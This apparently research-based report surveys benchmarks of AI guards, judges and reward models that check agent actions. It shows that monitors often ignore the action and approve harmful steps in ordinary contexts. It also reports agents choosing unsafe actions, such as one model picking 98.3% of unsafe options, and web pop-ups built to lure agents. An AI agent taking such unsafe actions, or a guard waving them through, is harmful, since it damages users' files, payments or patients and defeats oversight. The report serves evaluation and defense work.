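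*Agent-RewardBench* (Men, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested this use with general-purpose models that can read images. Each model saw two responses to the same step of a task and had to pick the better one. Of the 1,136 pairs, 182 concerned safety. Some of these came from web tasks with pop-ups designed to lure the agent into unsafe actions, and others from hazardous household situations.

GPT-4o picked the better response in 73.2% of planning pairs but only 39.2% of safety pairs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 71.2% and 22.4%. Every pair appeared in both orders, so a judge that ignored the responses would have scored 50%. Both models scored below that on safety, so they did respond to the action but often preferred the unsafe one.

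Part of this result may come from how Men and colleagues selected the pairs. They kept pairs that were moderately or very difficult for three smaller models, which favours pairs whose unsafe response looks attractive. However, they filtered the planning pairs the same way, and the larger models did well on those. All the models date from 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

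### Approving a single action

A *guard* is a model that checks an action before the agent carries it out. *ToolSafe* (2026) formalises a set-up in which the guard receives the proposed action, the user's request, the history so far and, where available, a description of the tool.

The threshold of 0.4 approves every action in the easy chore and the even chore, and refuses every action in the hard one. An accurate scorer would lead to the same six decisions, because the true chances of success are at least 0.45 in the first two chores and at most 0.15 in the hard one. A threshold on the chance of success mostly separates easy tasks from hard ones when the actions within each task differ so little.

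The fault becomes dangerous when the agent proposes a much worse action. Suppose a third action in the easy chore has a 5% chance of success. An accurate scorer would give it 0.05, and the threshold would block it. A scorer whose output always stays within 0.02 of the chore's average of 0.90 would give it at least 0.88, and the action would be approved. Raising the threshold would not help, because a threshold high enough to block this action would also block most good ones.

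*GuardianBench* (Lu, Liu et al., 2026) measures this fault most directly. Each of its 1,512 pairs combines a picture of a household scene with a safe and an unsafe instruction, so the picture is the context and the instruction is the action. In one scene, lighting a scented candle on the coffee table is safe, but lighting it and putting it on the windowsill could set fire to the curtains. Neither the picture nor the unsafe instruction looks dangerous on its own.

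On average, thirteen models judged both the safe and the unsafe instruction correctly in only 24.1% of pairs. In 70.0% of pairs they gave both instructions the same verdict, usually approval. They recognised 88.1% of the safe instructions but only 30.1% of the unsafe ones. Coin tosses would also get both right in 25% of pairs, but the two verdicts would differ in half of the pairs. The models' verdicts differed in only 30.0% of pairs, and in four fifths of those both verdicts were correct.

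The problem looked smaller when accuracy was measured over individual instructions. GPT-5.2 judged 56.8% of the instructions correctly but only 15.7% of the pairs. A model that approved everything would judge about 50% of the instructions correctly and none of the pairs.

The main pictures were computer-generated. On 50 pairs of real photographs, the 16 models averaged 49.4%, which was better than on the main pictures, but GPT-5.2 reached only 30.0%. In an automated review of the models' explanations, most errors began with a failure to mention the object that made the difference, such as the curtains.

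Training on matched pairs corrected much of this. Lu and colleagues trained two small models on 1,209 of the pairs, using GRPO and an extra loss on the final verdict. Accuracy on the remaining pairs rose from 27.7% and 10.2% to 90.8% for both models. With GRPO alone, accuracy reached 74.3% and 81.2%. Each scene had one safe and one unsafe instruction, so learning which scenes were risky could not improve accuracy. The test pairs came from the same source as the training pairs, which makes this test easier than one in an unfamiliar setting.

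### The same action in a different context

*SameFact* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested for the reverse fault with 300 pairs of cases that keep the proposed action fixed and change one fact. For example, a policy permits the agent to upload a file in one version and forbids it in the other. Six models blocked the action 53 to 73 percentage points more often when the fact made it unsafe. A perfect judge would show a difference of 100 points.

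The same models responded less to that fact when they had to choose the next action themselves, and the difference fell to between 2 and 42 points. GLM-4.7-Flash blocked 59.4% of the unsafe actions as a judge but chose 98.3% of them as an agent. Asking a model to judge an action separately can therefore catch some mistakes that it would make when acting, but a good result as a judge is weak evidence that the model will act safely.

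*AURA-Eval* (2026) uses a similar design, in which small edits to a scenario reverse the safety label while the agent's steps stay the same. These tests complement GuardianBench but can't replace it, because a guard that rated the situation and ignored the action could pass them.

### Why the averages look normal

A guard that ignores the action can pass the usual checks. In an example with invented numbers, an agent proposes 1,000 actions, most in ordinary-looking contexts.

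| Context | Harmful actions | Safe actions | Guard's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | 890 | approves all 900 |
| Alarming | 90 | 10 | refuses all 100 |

The guard approves every harmful action in an ordinary context and refuses every safe action in an alarming one. It still judges 98% of actions correctly, blocks 90% of the harmful ones, and approves 900 actions, as many as a perfect guard would.

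In the alarming contexts, the guard refuses the harmful actions, though for the wrong reason. In the ordinary contexts, b(x) pushes the score towards approval, so only the action part of the score can lead to a refusal. The fault therefore matters most when a harmful action comes up during routine work. Refusing a safe action because its context is alarming is less dangerous but still a problem. *StepGuard* (2026) gives an example in which the context contains a malicious request but the agent's actions are safe, and a guard should approve them.

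*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) provides a real case in which average accuracy is hard to interpret. Guards labeled 324 proposed computer actions as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. The best guard, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, was right 79.9% of the time. The actions came from four sources, and giving every action its source's most common label would have scored 80.6%.

That doesn't prove that the guard ignored the actions. The guard did well on two sources that used the same kind of interrupted task with different proposed actions. It also got all 49 actions from ordinary runs right, but always answering "allowed" would have done the same. On 58 actions from tasks with an added hazard, it was right 50.0% of the time, below the 53.4% that always answering "allowed" would have scored.

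Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan also used this guard on a working agent. They gave the agent 45 tasks with added hazards, such as unrelated browsing history that it had to preserve. The agent finished 37.8% of the tasks unsafely on its own and 33.3% with the guard, a difference of two tasks. The guard made one unsafe run safe and stopped another unsafe run, but it also stopped a run that had been safe without it.

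### Grading finished runs

When a judge grades a whole run, the user's request is the context and everything the agent did is the action. A judge that ignores the action gives a faulty run the same grade as a correct run of the same task. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) tested for this in a simulated customer-support desk by copying correct runs and changing one step in each copy. In one such change, the agent issued a refund without first checking that the customer was eligible.

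His main measure, *paired discrimination*, is

Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their correct originals flagged.

Δ is the share of faulty runs a judge flags minus the share of correct runs it flags. A judge that ignores the fault has an expected Δ of zero, however many faulty runs it flags. An 8-billion-parameter judge flagged 99% of the faulty runs and all of the correct ones, so its Δ was −0.01. For the four fault types that left the final reply unchanged, a 14-billion-parameter judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of faults. Its Δ for these was zero because it flagged the same replies in the correct runs.

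The same 14-billion-parameter model did much better when it was given every step and told to check each one. It flagged 86% of faulty runs and none of 100 correct runs, but it still missed most invented promises in the final reply. It was also less reliable on errors an agent made on its own. In a later version of the test, it flagged 44 of 50 runs that Mohammadi had cut short, but only 6 of 13 runs in which a real agent had stopped too early.

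Ghafouri applied this design to agents that work with medical records in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026). She made 416 faulty runs, with errors such as a tenfold overdose or an order for the wrong patient, and tested six judges. The judges that saw only the final answer flagged 56% of the correct runs, and their Δ was −0.01 for errors that left the answer unchanged. When judges saw the full record, the average Δ was 0.75.

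The hardest errors were wrongly reported test results, with a Δ of 0.45. In nine of 40 "safe" verdicts reviewed, the judge noted in its explanation that the reported value contradicted the medical record but still gave a verdict of "safe". Showing the judges the agent's reasoning as well lowered Δ for these errors by 0.18.

Most other evaluations don't match the runs in this way. In *BARC-Bench* (2026), which studies harmful actions that follow from harmless requests, GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the majority of human reviewers on 90.0% of 300 runs. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026), a verifier in a simulated shop rejected 61% of incorrect runs and 17% of correct ones. Some of that difference could come from the tasks, because agents fail more often at hard tasks and a verifier can learn to reject runs on those tasks more often.

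Benchmarks of reward models for computer-use agents leave a similar gap. *OSReward* (2026) compares models' verdicts on finished runs with human verdicts on several platforms, and *CUARewardBench* (2025) also tests whether models can tell if each step was correct. *SeekJudge* (2026), which trains agents on a model's verdicts instead of hand-written rules, notes that two other benchmarks don't label individual steps. Even with step labels, a recorded run contains only one action for each screen.

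*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) points out that the safe and the unsafe action can be different clicks on the same screen. Apart from the pop-up tests by Men and colleagues, no published work appears to report how often a reward model for computer-use agents ranks the safe click higher.

### What other checks can cover

A developer can judge the state that an action produces instead of the action itself. In OSGuard, the agent reached the nominal goal in all 45 tasks. Only additional checks of the final state, such as whether files and permissions were intact, showed that more than a third of the runs were unsafe. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan had to build the modified tasks by hand and write separate checks for each. Such checks also can't detect a mistake that the final state doesn't record. For example, a refund of the right amount leaves the same balance whether or not the agent checked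 the customer's eligibility.

Checking the state an action would produce before the agent takes it requires a copy of the environment or a world model, like the one Gao and colleagues used for their household agent. But their world model usually failed to predict newly revealed objects, and an unexpected harm may also depend on something hidden until the agent acts.

Rules can catch specific actions regardless of context. In Ghafouri's study, a rule-based checker found all 38 skipped laboratory tests but none of the 60 wrong medical codes, while a majority vote of the judges found all the wrong codes. Of all the errors, the rules detected 71%, the judges 87%, and the two together 97%. Ghafouri had used the same checker to select the correct runs, so this comparison can't measure how often the rules would raise false alarms.

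Mohammadi's experience suggests that false alarms can be common. A rule that required the agent's steps to follow a fixed order caught all 50 faults of one type and flagged no correct runs in the test set. With a real agent, the same rule flagged 27 of 47 runs that the other rules had passed.

Human reviewers can judge an action in its context, but they only have time to review some actions. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) trains a guard to execute an action, refuse it or refer it to a person. If that guard ignores the action, it sends people the wrong cases. In the example with 1,000 actions, reviewing the 100 refusals would correct the refusal of ten safe actions but find none of the ten harmful actions that the guard approved. Reviewing a random tenth of the approvals would add 90 reviews and find one of those ten harmful actions on average.

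Even a fairly good judge creates a lot of work for reviewers when harmful actions are rare. Ghafouri calculates that if 1% of runs contained an error, reviewers would investigate three false alarms for every real error the best judge flagged.

### Actions that cannot be undone

Judging the resulting state works best when someone can restore the earlier one. *Task-State Governance* (2026) distinguishes actions the agent can fully reverse, such as clearing a draft, from those it can only compensate for, such as sending a mistaken message, which it can follow with a correction. Others are irreversible, such as deleting an account's archives or completing a payment. A low score after a payment may help explain what went wrong, but it comes too late to prevent it.

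*Parallax* (2026) describes a system that saves a copy before an agent overwrites or deletes something. This protects files and databases that the system controls, but it can't undo effects elsewhere. For example, *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) notes that restoring a local file does not withdraw a software release. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) warns that restoring an old copy may also erase a colleague's later work.

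*Can You Undo It?* sorts an agent's tool calls into five classes of reversibility and by default asks for permission before those in the upper three. The request depends on the type of action, not on a learned score, so it still occurs when the context looks ordinary. Harmless actions in those classes also cause an interruption. Actions in the other two classes are subject only to the developer's other checks, and the agent may repeat a small reversible mistake many times before anyone notices.
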